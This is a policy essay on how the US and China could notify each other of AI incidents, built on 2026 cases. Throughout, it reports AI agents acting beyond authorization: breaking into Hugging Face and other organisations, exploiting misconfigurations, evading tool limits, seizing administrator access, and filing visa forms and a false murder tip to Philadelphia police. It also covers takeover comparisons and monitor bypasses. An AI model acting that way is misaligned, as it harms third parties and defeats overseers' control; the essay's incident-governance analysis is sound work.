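In each test, Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues the wrong aims. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

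*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company found a fourth case in September. All four happened in tests from the same supplier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's late-August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes other configuration errors that models had used in its own test environments, none of which led to a breach outside those environments.

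Reasonable people could disagree about whether these were control incidents. The models did what the prompt asked, the prompt set no limits on where to look, and Anthropic itself wrote that attacking an external system was in line with the task. But a fictional exercise implies that real companies are off limits, and the federal definition covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones. According to National Law Review, the federal agencies' examples of a control incident include "exploiting a weakness introduced by human error," so a misconfiguration does not seem to be an excuse.

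I think the second reading is better, particularly for Opus 4.7, whose written reasoning correctly identified the system as real in every run. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting could credibly defend the first reading.

The draft access trigger has a loophole here too. It applies only if the sender "has not established that anyone ordered the agent" to enter the system, and Anthropic had ordered its agents to attack something. The exception should cover only an order to enter that particular system.

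Victims' locations can also be hard to determine. Mythos 5's package was available to anyone for about an hour, and the 15 systems that ran it could have been in several countries. A developer may be unable to tell within a day whether any of them was in China. If the clause requires proof that a victim was in the other country, notice will be delayed until the developer has that proof.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

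Two smaller cases involved public web forms, which anyone can fill in without breaking into a system. In the first, an Anthropic test model filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website. A department spokesman quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* said officials did not process the applications because all were incomplete.

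Outsiders can establish little about these events, and even the dates of the visa applications are uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a partisan commentary, cites a State Department official who dated 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, drawing on foreign press reports, dates both batches to 2026. PJ Media's version looks more likely because it names a source in the department.

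Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour that had "minimal real-world impact": submitting sensitive forms, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The White House's Super Intelligence Force described the same incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both had an interest in how the incidents were described, since Anthropic would want to look careful and the new task force would want to look needed. However, Anthropic had briefed the White House, so both were working from the same facts.

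In the second case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. It claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty. The site's spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police found no breach of their systems, but told Anthropic that its delay in detecting and reporting the tip was "unacceptable".

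Anthropic thought that the model had been producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. According to Reporter, a Greek news site, the instructions barred the model from logging in to or creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything that could have destructive consequences. They did not expressly forbid submitting forms.

I would call the tip a minor control incident, though without much confidence. The message went to a spam folder and had no consequences, and the model arguably broke no rule, so the tip may not qualify if only what happened counts. But a false witness statement could have sent detectives after an innocent person, which seems destructive enough to qualify if the definition also covers what could have happened.

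The visa forms are a slightly clearer case, because the task required a practice form and the model used a real one. Hoefer connects Anthropic's account of a failed practice form with the State Department site, although PJ Media points out that Anthropic never named the agency in that example. It is still hard to call 20 forms that nobody processed "significant". Neither case meets the access trigger on an ordinary reading, because both websites invite submissions from the public.

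Two governments probably don't need to notify each other when an American model sends a tip containing invented evidence to an American police force. That is less obvious if the same model sends the tip to the police in Shanghai, who might well see it as foreign interference. None of the three triggers would cover the Shanghai case, but a test of whether the other side could mistake the event for an attack would.

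OpenAI's agents also had unplanned contact with American government sites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The article also says that Transluce, an AI research laboratory, recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on an Education Department site by agents that were presumably OpenAI's. A failed attack on an outside system is a good example of a near-miss, assuming nobody ordered it.

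### Google and Meta

Models from Google and Meta also entered outside companies' systems during tests, but much less is public about these incidents. TechRadar's columnist counts both companies among the four laboratories that disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents between July and October. He dates a breach by Google's Gemini to May and says Google took roughly four months to confirm it. Without knowing the victims' countries or the models' instructions, it is impossible to apply an access trigger and almost impossible to apply a control trigger. If the models broke in without being instructed to, these would count as control incidents for the same reason as Anthropic's.

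### An attack with a human behind it

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Beijing routinely rejects such accusations.

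This was probably the most hostile of these incidents, and none of the triggers would have covered it. Nobody died. The agent was following the hackers' instructions, so it was not a control incident. The access draft excludes intrusions that somebody ordered, and the misuse draft covers only non-state groups.

A wider trigger would have required Washington to tell Beijing that an American company had caught hackers it believed were Beijing's own. The notice would have warned the attackers if Washington had sent it while Anthropic was still watching the accounts. By the time Anthropic had closed the accounts and published its findings, the notice would have contained nothing new to them.

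A message could help in one situation, where a contractor had acted without the Chinese leadership's knowledge. A private question might then have let Beijing stop him without admitting anything. That is a reason to allow such messages, but not to require them. Excluding state attacks therefore seems right, even though it leaves out the case that worried many people most.

### The triggers compared

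The harm column applies SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk and, for cases where a developer loses control of a model, its requirement that an injury occurred. The last column shows whether an agent run from one country entered a system in any other country without permission and without being ordered to.

| Incident | Harm trigger | Control incident | Cross-border access |
|---|---|---|---|
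| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No | Yes | No, on the facts published |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | No | Probably yes | Yes, in Australia |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | No | Probably yes, but disputable | Unknown, as the countries are not public |
| Visa forms at the State Department | No | Disputable | No |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | Disputable | No |
| Google and Meta models in outside companies | None known | Probably yes | Unknown |
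| Espionage campaign using Claude Code | No | No | No, because people ordered it |

Lower thresholds would barely change the harm column. No one died in these incidents, so lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to 30, or even to one, would make no difference. Neither Chan's standard of serious physical or economic harm nor the draft based on 30 deaths or a day-long outage would have required a notice. China's reporting grades start at a leak of personal data on more than a million people, while the database that Opus 4.7 reached had several hundred rows.

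Harm triggers may still be useful, since they are meant for disasters and there has not been one. But two governments that relied on a harm trigger alone would have sent each other no notices in a year when AI agents repeatedly broke into other people's computers.

Control triggers have the opposite problem, though it may be milder than it first appears. By TechRadar's count, the four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in four months, or about one every four days. The columnist's own tally is over 80, or one every day and a half. In about half of the disclosed accounts, the actions reached an outside party. A trigger that required both a control incident and an outside victim would have produced about 15 notices, or roughly one every eight days, which a staffed office could handle.

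These figures cover only what companies found and chose to publish, so the true number could be far higher. A duty to report could raise the reported number by giving companies a reason to look harder, or lower it by giving them a reason to classify incidents more narrowly.

All four laboratories are American, so if both governments had applied a control trigger last summer, nearly every notice would have gone from Washington to Beijing. Chinese agents may have caused fewer incidents, or Chinese companies may have looked for incidents less or published less about them. An American negotiator probably wouldn't accept the first explanation without a way to check it.

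In the disputable cases, assessors can agree on what the agent did and still disagree about what its operator had allowed, because the operator never wrote it down or wrote down something false. An access trigger avoids most of these disagreements because it depends on the victim's permission, not the operator's. So I would still start with access, and widen the trigger to systems in third countries if the two sides could handle the extra notices.

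### Did the Hugging Face case resemble a takeover attempt?

In three public lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano argued that the Hugging Face intrusion deserves far more attention than its damage alone would justify. He helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but he was speaking for himself in the lectures.

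Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would control Earth and people could not stop them. According to the summary published with the lectures, he holds that the July intrusion followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The two main escalations it lacked were agents treating humans as obstacles to overcome and agents aiming to take over completely.

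Much of what OpenAI reported fits this description. Agents shared information and tools with one another, gained powers that nobody had given them and moved from one system to the next. On 19 July, agents took administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. That same day, agents in a separate test, running a different model, had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to an internal service.

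The summary describes the Hugging Face hack as ending with the agents taking over the cluster that ran their evaluation. But OpenAI treats the hack and the takeover as separate, and says that the activity against its own infrastructure did not contribute to the breach of Hugging Face. Different agents in different test runs did different parts. This weakens the comparison with a single plan, although it may not be very comforting, because the later agents could build on the earlier ones' work without a plan.

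Milder readings appeared well before the lectures, so none of them is a reply to Christiano. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, and somewhat cautiously. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. His statement is about the company and doesn't address what the agents were doing.

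Carreira and Christiano may disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that the agents were not trying to do damage for its own sake. They differ on whether agents that break into a company to pass a test are most of the way to something worse, or whether their lack of ambition matters more. I lean towards taking the resemblance seriously as a warning about what agents can now do, but I doubt it reveals much about what goals later agents will have.

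Nobody has to settle this to define a trigger. Ambition and hostility to humans are very hard to establish from logs, and two governments would argue about them for months, but an engineer can confirm unauthorized administrator access the same day. A trigger based on such facts would give warning before the two missing escalations appeared if Christiano is right, and would still have alerted defenders to a large, fast-moving intrusion if he is wrong.

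## How fast must a notice go, and what must it say?

A 24-hour deadline would have changed little in most of the cases below, because the developers took weeks or months to notice what their agents had done. In three of the four cases, they told the victims within nine days of finding out. An agreement therefore needs to limit both how long a developer may leave its logs unread and how long it may wait to report a known incident. The first message can be very short if it tells defenders what to look for and the sender can correct it later.

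### When the clock starts

A reporting clock could start when the event occurs, when the developer detects something, when somebody judges the event serious, or when the government learns of it. In the Hugging Face case these moments were up to nine days apart. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the date of the complaint to law enforcement, which comes from The Record.

| The clock starts when | Date in July 2026 | A 24-hour limit ends | Difficulty |
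|---|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | 11 July, when agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines | 12 July | OpenAI did not know about it |
| The developer detects something | 19 July, when a monitoring tool raised an alert | 20 July | The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and did not point to Hugging Face |
| The developer judges the event serious | 20 July, when staff found evidence linking their agents to the attack | 21 July | A slow investigation postpones the deadline |
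| The government learns of it | By 16 July, if Hugging Face's complaint reached federal officials | 17 July | Officials would have known of an attack by an AI agent, but not whose agent it was |

If the deadline is counted from the event, a developer can miss it before learning about the event. Counting from detection is fairer, but it gives the developer a reason not to look very hard for incidents. The parties could also dispute what was detected, since OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July came before the attack on Hugging Face.

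If the deadline for a notice runs from when the government learns of an incident, the notice can be on time and still arrive long after the incident. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, according to the White House, Anthropic contacted the White House's Super Intelligence Force on 9 October about incidents the company had found in late September. One of the cases Anthropic disclosed that day was the false murder tip, which its model had sent to the Philadelphia police 83 days earlier. If Washington had told Beijing within an hour of hearing from Anthropic, it would have met the deadline despite that delay.

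New York's test of reasonable belief seems the best starting point available for companies. The government could then have a second, much shorter deadline, counted from when it receives the company's message.

US federal policy does not yet set a deadline for these notices. Officials said on 9 October that AI companies must notify affected parties, but the White House statement, as Ghaffary reported it, did not specify a number of hours. Lee and Hedlin point out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, has no reporting deadlines either.

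### How long it took in 2026

Hoefer finds at least three different clocks in the Philadelphia case. Separating them shows where the time went, there and in the other incidents.

| Incident | Event | Developer finds it | Victim hears from developer | Event to finding | Finding to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days | Same day |
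| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | Reportedly August | 10 September | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |

The first two rows are based on the companies' own accounts. The Philadelphia dates come from the police statement, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anderson (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October.

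The Medicare dates are much less certain. The source used here for the June and September dates is a timeline in Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a partisan repost, not a direct statement from OpenAI or the Australian government. The August discovery date is only approximate, so we can't tell whether OpenAI was mainly slow to notice the access or slow to report it.

Slow detection and slow reporting need different remedies, though Philadelphia's police complained about them together. If Anthropic had reported the tip within 24 hours of finding it, the police would have heard after 73 days instead of 81. If it had instead checked every log within a week but still taken nine days to report, they would have heard within 16 days. Doing both would have meant they heard within eight days.

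This assumes a weekly check would have flagged the tip as a problem, which is far from certain. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts in the search that The Next Web described, too many for staff to read. Even if software wrongly flagged only one transcript in 10,000, people would have to review about 48,100 harmless ones. A requirement to check logs quickly would be more practical if it began with agents that have internet access or that the developer is testing for hacking ability.

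The parties cannot rely on victims to detect incidents themselves. Hugging Face caught the attack itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records the whole time, marked as spam, but they could not have known from its contents that a machine had written it.

### A notice in stages

In a staged notice, the sender gives a short warning first and adds facts as it establishes them. The European Union already requires this for cyber incidents under its NIS2 Directive of 2022. Organisations in important sectors must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. A US-China channel could use the same sequence, with shorter deadlines while an agent is still active.

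In an **immediate warning**, the sender says what it has observed and what the other side should do at once. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July is a reasonable model. The company said that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but named no culprit because it did not know who was responsible. According to Dubach's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the notice also reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, while the company was still working out the effects on customers.

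The warning should also give the date and time of the next message. Otherwise the recipient cannot tell whether silence means that the incident is over or that the sender has stopped cooperating. OpenAI's (2026) public notice of 21 July promised a technical report "in the coming weeks". That was precise enough for the public, but it would not be for a duty officer dealing with an intruder on a hospital network.

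In the **technical update**, the sender supplies the traces, the list of affected systems and the protective steps that have worked. Hugging Face published its technical reconstruction on 27 July, 11 days after the first notice, with a detailed timeline and findings about customer content. That is quick for a public report but too slow for a government whose networks may be affected next. An agreement could require an update within 72 hours of the warning, even if the sender can report only that it has learned nothing new, and another whenever the facts change significantly.

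A **closing report** explains the cause, the damage and the repairs. OpenAI published its 37-page account on 26 August, 37 days after finding the link to Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the earlier alerts.

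A closing report should therefore start at the first warning sign, not at the first damage. It should also give the times at which the event occurred, was detected, was judged serious and was reported to the government, so that the recipient can see where any delay arose. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked for a complete timeline and the names of anyone responsible for reviewing the network logs. A foreign government would not need the names, but it would want to know whether anybody had been reading the logs.

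**Correction or withdrawal.** Early notices will contain mistakes. Dubach records that Hugging Face later corrected what it had said about the length of the attack and the datasets, and on 30 July what it had said about the role of third parties. Each correction in a bilateral channel should carry the original message's number and state exactly which fact has changed, because the recipient may already have passed the mistaken version to a hundred hospitals.

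A sender also needs a quick way to cancel a warning. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent residents a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way, partly because nobody had prepared one. The AI channel's operators could keep a cancellation message ready and let the duty officer send it without asking a minister. The recipient should confirm a cancellation by a separate route, since an intruder in the channel might try to cancel a real warning.

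### What the message should contain

Article 5 of the Early Notification Convention lists what a government must tell its neighbours after a nuclear accident. The government needs to send only the data "as then available" and must supplement them at appropriate intervals, so it can't withhold a notice because its information is incomplete. Most of the listed items have a fairly close equivalent for AI incidents.

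| Nuclear notice, Article 5 | Illustrative AI equivalent | In the first warning? | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the activity began and what the system did | Yes | How long the developer's monitoring missed it |
| Facility or activity involved | Type of system, such as an agent, copied weights or a military system | Yes, in general terms | The existence or abilities of an unreleased model |
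| Assumed or established cause, and likely development | Whether it is continuing, whether the operator can stop it, and the suspected cause | Yes, except the cause | A flaw that nobody has repaired |
| Characteristics of the release | Affected systems, and traces such as internet addresses and account names | Yes, if known | Weak points in the victim's network |
| Weather and water conditions | Networks the agent could reach next, and passwords it holds | If known | Which networks are open to attack |
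| Results of environmental monitoring | What the logs show | Later | How the developer watches its models |
| Protective measures outside the site | Steps taken, and steps the recipient should take | Yes | Usually little |
| Predicted behaviour over time | What the agent was trying to do | Later | Details of a test or of training |

Article 5 distinguishes an assumed cause from an established one but has no general field for confidence. An AI notice should have such a field for each main claim, because the sender may be sure that an intrusion occurred but unsure whose agent did it. Percentage bands such as "under 25 per cent" and "over 75 per cent" would be clearer in translation than words. The Chinese word *kěnéng*, for example, can mean "possible" or "likely" depending on the context, and tired officials could easily misjudge which is meant.

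In the invented hospital case, a complete first warning could be as short as this:

> This is Notice 7, a first warning sent at 02:40 UTC on 14 March. An AI agent run by a US company entered a hospital network in Shanghai at about 21:00 UTC on 13 March. It is still active, and the company is trying to stop it. We know of no order for it to enter the network. We advise blocking the two internet addresses listed below and changing administrators' passwords. We are over 75 per cent confident that this agent is responsible. We do not know the cause. We will send the next message by 08:40 UTC today.

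The traces are probably the most useful field. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither side realised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers until 20 July, when they compared evidence. Credentials OpenAI had found among its agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. If they had compared these details on the 17th, they might have found the link three days earlier.

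OpenAI did not have to describe its model to make that match. Disclosing traces of an intrusion also usually reveals little to the victim, whose logs already contain many of them. The dangerous fields in a notice are those that explain how the agent got in and what else it could do. A sender can tell a hospital to disconnect a type of server without explaining the flaw in it.

Naming the victims needs more care. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report, partly because some had asked it not to. A notice to Beijing should name a Chinese hospital because officials there have to find it, but for victims outside China, a description such as "a power company in a third country" would usually be enough.

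Article 5 lets the recipient use the information without restriction unless the sender provided it in confidence. An AI channel should probably treat everything as confidential by default instead, except traces and protective steps. Without that exception, officials could receive a good warning and be unable to pass it to a hospital that needed it.

### What the receiving side needs

In summer Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington, so two offices that worked from nine to five would never be open at the same time. Incidents can also come to light outside office hours. Claude sent the Philadelphia tip at 11.27 p.m. on a Saturday. Anthropic identified its three intrusions on a Friday and told the affected organisations on the Monday, but a 24-hour limit would have run out over the weekend. Both governments would need staff on duty at all hours, with a technical specialist on call who could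 identify which networks to protect.

The operators would also need a fixed form, with the same numbered fields in both languages and all times in UTC. The free text could follow the practice of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Each government wrote in its own language and left the translation to the recipient, which avoided delays and mistakes at the sending end. The numbered fields would let a Chinese officer see that an agent was still active before anyone had translated the free text.

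An automatic receipt shows only that a message has arrived, so a person should acknowledge the message within, say, 15 minutes, repeating the notice number and the most urgent field. If no acknowledgement comes, the sender should telephone the duty office and then the embassy. These steps would help the sender show that it had warned the other side, and would make it harder for the recipient to claim that the message had been lost.

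Hotline operators also exchanged test messages every hour. For an AI channel, one or two a day could be enough, plus an occasional unannounced drill in which staff have to answer and then find the right hospital or power company. Every page of a drill message would need a clear label, because a training scenario on live American screens caused the false alarm of 1979. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues more broadly for regular contact before the first emergency.

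Duty officers need a written rule for waking their superiors, because they may hesitate to do so over an unconfirmed report. An illustrative rule would send a notice to a named senior official within 30 minutes if it met any of these conditions:

- the agent is active in a military, nuclear, power or hospital network;
- the operator cannot stop it;
- the recipient's armed forces could mistake the activity for an attack.

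Cases that affect nuclear command would go directly to the head of government. For all other cases, the official would decide whether to tell the head of government. Anyone who passes the message on should include the confidence figures. If a summary left out the words "cause: unknown", a warning about a stray agent could be read as a report of an American attack.

### Speed against accuracy

The timeline in OpenAI's report strongly supports fast notice. Agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 UTC on 11 July and had begun copying the company's private code by 00:50 on 13 July, less than 33 hours later. If OpenAI had noticed the first command at once, a warning sent at the end of a 24-hour limit would have reached Hugging Face almost nine hours before the copying. Under New York's 72-hour limit, the warning could have arrived as late as 14 July, after the attack was over.

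Agents can also quickly pass on what they steal. Within half an hour of first extracting information from a Hugging Face server, they had posted credentials where other agents could use them. So even a 24-hour limit is long while an agent is active, and a limit of an hour or two after the developer recognises the intrusion would be more useful. That seems realistic only if the notice needs to include very little.

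Accuracy matters most when a notice assigns blame, because a mistaken accusation between governments could do more damage than the intrusion. If Hugging Face had guessed on 16 July that a foreign state was behind the attack, it would have been wrong, and its guess might have influenced officials for the four days before OpenAI found the evidence.

A short wait can also make a notice much more useful. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert on 19 July, the company had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face, so a warning that day would have described only odd activity on OpenAI's own systems. By the next day, OpenAI could tell Hugging Face which credentials its agents held.

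The nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the false tip and its call to the police are harder to justify. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic gave the date of its notice as 8 October, a day later than the police did, and that Anthropic said it had shared the finding as soon as it finished its technical review. The police did not need a completed review to look for a form submitted at 11.27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic could have given them the form's submission time and text on 28 September and explained the model's behaviour later.

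The first warning should therefore put speed ahead of certainty for facts that a defender can act on, such as an address to block. The cause and the culprit's name can wait for the technical update. The parties would have to agree that an honest mistake in a first warning is not a breach if the sender corrects it promptly. Otherwise government lawyers would have good reason to hold every warning until they were sure of it.

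## How would an incident inside a company reach the other side?

An engineer who finds her company's AI agent inside a Chinese hospital's computer systems cannot use the US-China channel, because it is for the two governments. She has to tell her managers, the company has to tell a federal agency, and US officials have to decide whether to tell Beijing. A Chinese official then has to find the hospital. Neither government has published rules for most of this route. The company could also warn the hospital or a Chinese developer directly. That would probably be much faster, but a company cannot assure Beijing that the US government did not order the intrusion.

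### Inside the company

Most incidents are never reported outside the company, and most probably shouldn't be. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relayed an Axios report that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most had caused no known harm. Someone has to pick out the few that matter, and that person can get it wrong, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they let a hacking test continue after an alert. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI had described its incident-response programmes and said it was still improving its protocols for AI safety incidents.

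With a factual trigger, the engineer would not have to ask a lawyer first whether the event was "significant".

If her managers decide to say nothing, California's SB 53 gives her some protection if she reports the incident herself. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law would not protect her for calling the Chinese embassy. Even if she went to a US authority, she could not be sure that the protection applied, because an agent that has injured nobody may not pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

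### Domestic reporting before a shared threshold

Triolo told VOA that domestic reporting duties would have to come before a shared threshold. Without those duties, Washington could promise to report every stray AI agent on a Chinese network and break the promise without knowing.

The domestic threshold should also be lower than the bilateral one. Officials could then look at doubtful cases and decide which to pass on. If both thresholds were the same, company lawyers would in effect decide which incidents Beijing heard about.

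*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a 2026 assessment of national AI governance, uses criteria that could serve as a checklist for this domestic stage, including whether an official reporting channel exists, whether the law requires reports, whether the rules cover near-misses, and whether institutions have formal arrangements for passing reports to one another. The last is easy to overlook. For example, California's officials may forward an incident report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require them to.

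*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI poses extreme security risks, as civilian nuclear power and aviation do, and so needs a mandatory national incident regime. The regime would cover incidents after deployment. Most of the serious cases of 2026 happened in tests, so a US law based on this proposal might have missed them.

Congress may take a while to pass any such law. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, wants such laws to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he sees signs of very large majorities for whistleblower protection and for mandatory incident reports to Congress. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican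 representatives to override a veto by Trump.

The two governments therefore shouldn't wait for perfect domestic rules before agreeing on a narrow trigger for reporting incidents to each other. They could apply it now to whatever companies already tell them, and use its wording as the model for a domestic rule requiring companies to report.

### Washington since October 2026

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

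That month, the force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relayed Axios's reporting. The article also noted that nobody had specified how the government would monitor compliance. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force's leaders also warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

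At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the force assigned Michael to design the reporting system. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* quotes the White House's description of "early warnings and systemized notifications". The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Two days later Clayton said that the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). That suggests the October demand was not yet a legal obligation.

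Little has been made public since. On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Soon afterwards, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had still not announced mandatory reporting.

On 3 December, US officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to announce controls against models entering systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such controls could help companies notice a stray agent sooner, but the published account did not mention a form, deadline or office for reporting incidents.

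The task force has 120 days to finish its work. MeriTalk counts from the task force's creation, which makes its recommendations due on 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, which makes them due on 12 February.

Developers can already share information voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, must report some incidents to California, and may soon have duties to CISA as well. Michael's system would add another place to report. CISA has long experience of handling cyber incidents, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that it had no visible part in the new task force. A company might report an incident to one office and assume that the others would hear about it.

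Under the planned federal cyber rule, a company could skip its report to CISA if it had already reported to another federal agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review. As a partial solution, Michael's office could make similar agreements, so that one report would reach everyone who needed it.

Nobody has said who would then decide to notify Beijing. Michael works at the Pentagon, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the dialogue with China. If all three had to approve each notice, a warning could easily be delayed overnight. They could instead agree beforehand to let a duty officer send any notice that meets a factual trigger, and keep the clearance process for doubtful cases.

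### The Chinese route

Chinese companies have a clearer first step, because most already have to report serious network incidents to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Since January 2023, deepfake services have also had to report illegal content to the same regulator, according to an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute. A 2024 review, *AI incident reporting*, describes the draft of the network-incident rules as an attempt to merge scattered duties and prepare for more advanced AI. The regulator is therefore the body most likely to receive a report of an AI incident.

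But the network-incident rules probably do not cover damage that occurs only abroad, so the regulator might never hear about damage that a Chinese company's AI agent caused in an American hospital.

Beijing has not said which body would receive American notices or send China's. The table lists some plausible candidates, based on the work they already do.

| Possible operator | Reason to choose it | Difficulty |
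|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Companies already report incidents to it | It also censors online content, so American companies may not trust it with their information |
| CNCERT, the national computer emergency team | It exchanges technical warnings with foreign teams | It could not speak for China's leaders about intentions |
| Ministry of Public Security | Its minister co-chaired a cybercrime dialogue with the United States in 2015, which included plans for a hotline | Police may treat a warning as evidence for a prosecution |
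| Foreign ministry | It led the Chinese side at the Geneva talks in 2024 | It does not hold companies' logs |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | China presents it as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | It is a network of research bodies, with no known power over companies |

Vice premier He Lifeng leads the dialogue, so his office may choose the operator. Several bodies seem more likely to share the job than one to do it alone, perhaps with the internet regulator collecting the facts and the foreign ministry approving the message. American officials would need to know which body does what, because a notice sent to Chinese diplomats at night might not reach an engineer until morning.

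### Near-misses and candid reports

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, addressed the domestic part of the route in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. According to Hoefer, it recommends extending reporting regimes to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports.

When a firewall stops an agent, there is no victim to complain, so the company can easily keep the event to itself. If the law punished companies for such near-misses, or for describing them too frankly, many would probably stop looking for them.

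The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for the leading American developers, accepts that near-misses can matter for safety but prefers voluntary sharing. It argues that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early signals. This argument serves its members, who would have to comply with any mandatory rule. But the tens of thousands of cases under investigation give it some support, because a company that had to write a formal report on every blocked connection would have less time for the dangerous ones.

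If sharing is voluntary, a company can stop whenever the news gets embarrassing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also found little research on how to support people who report voluntarily, such as those without much technical knowledge. A sensible compromise would be to require reports of a few serious near-misses, such as a blocked attempt to copy a model's weights, and leave the rest voluntary.

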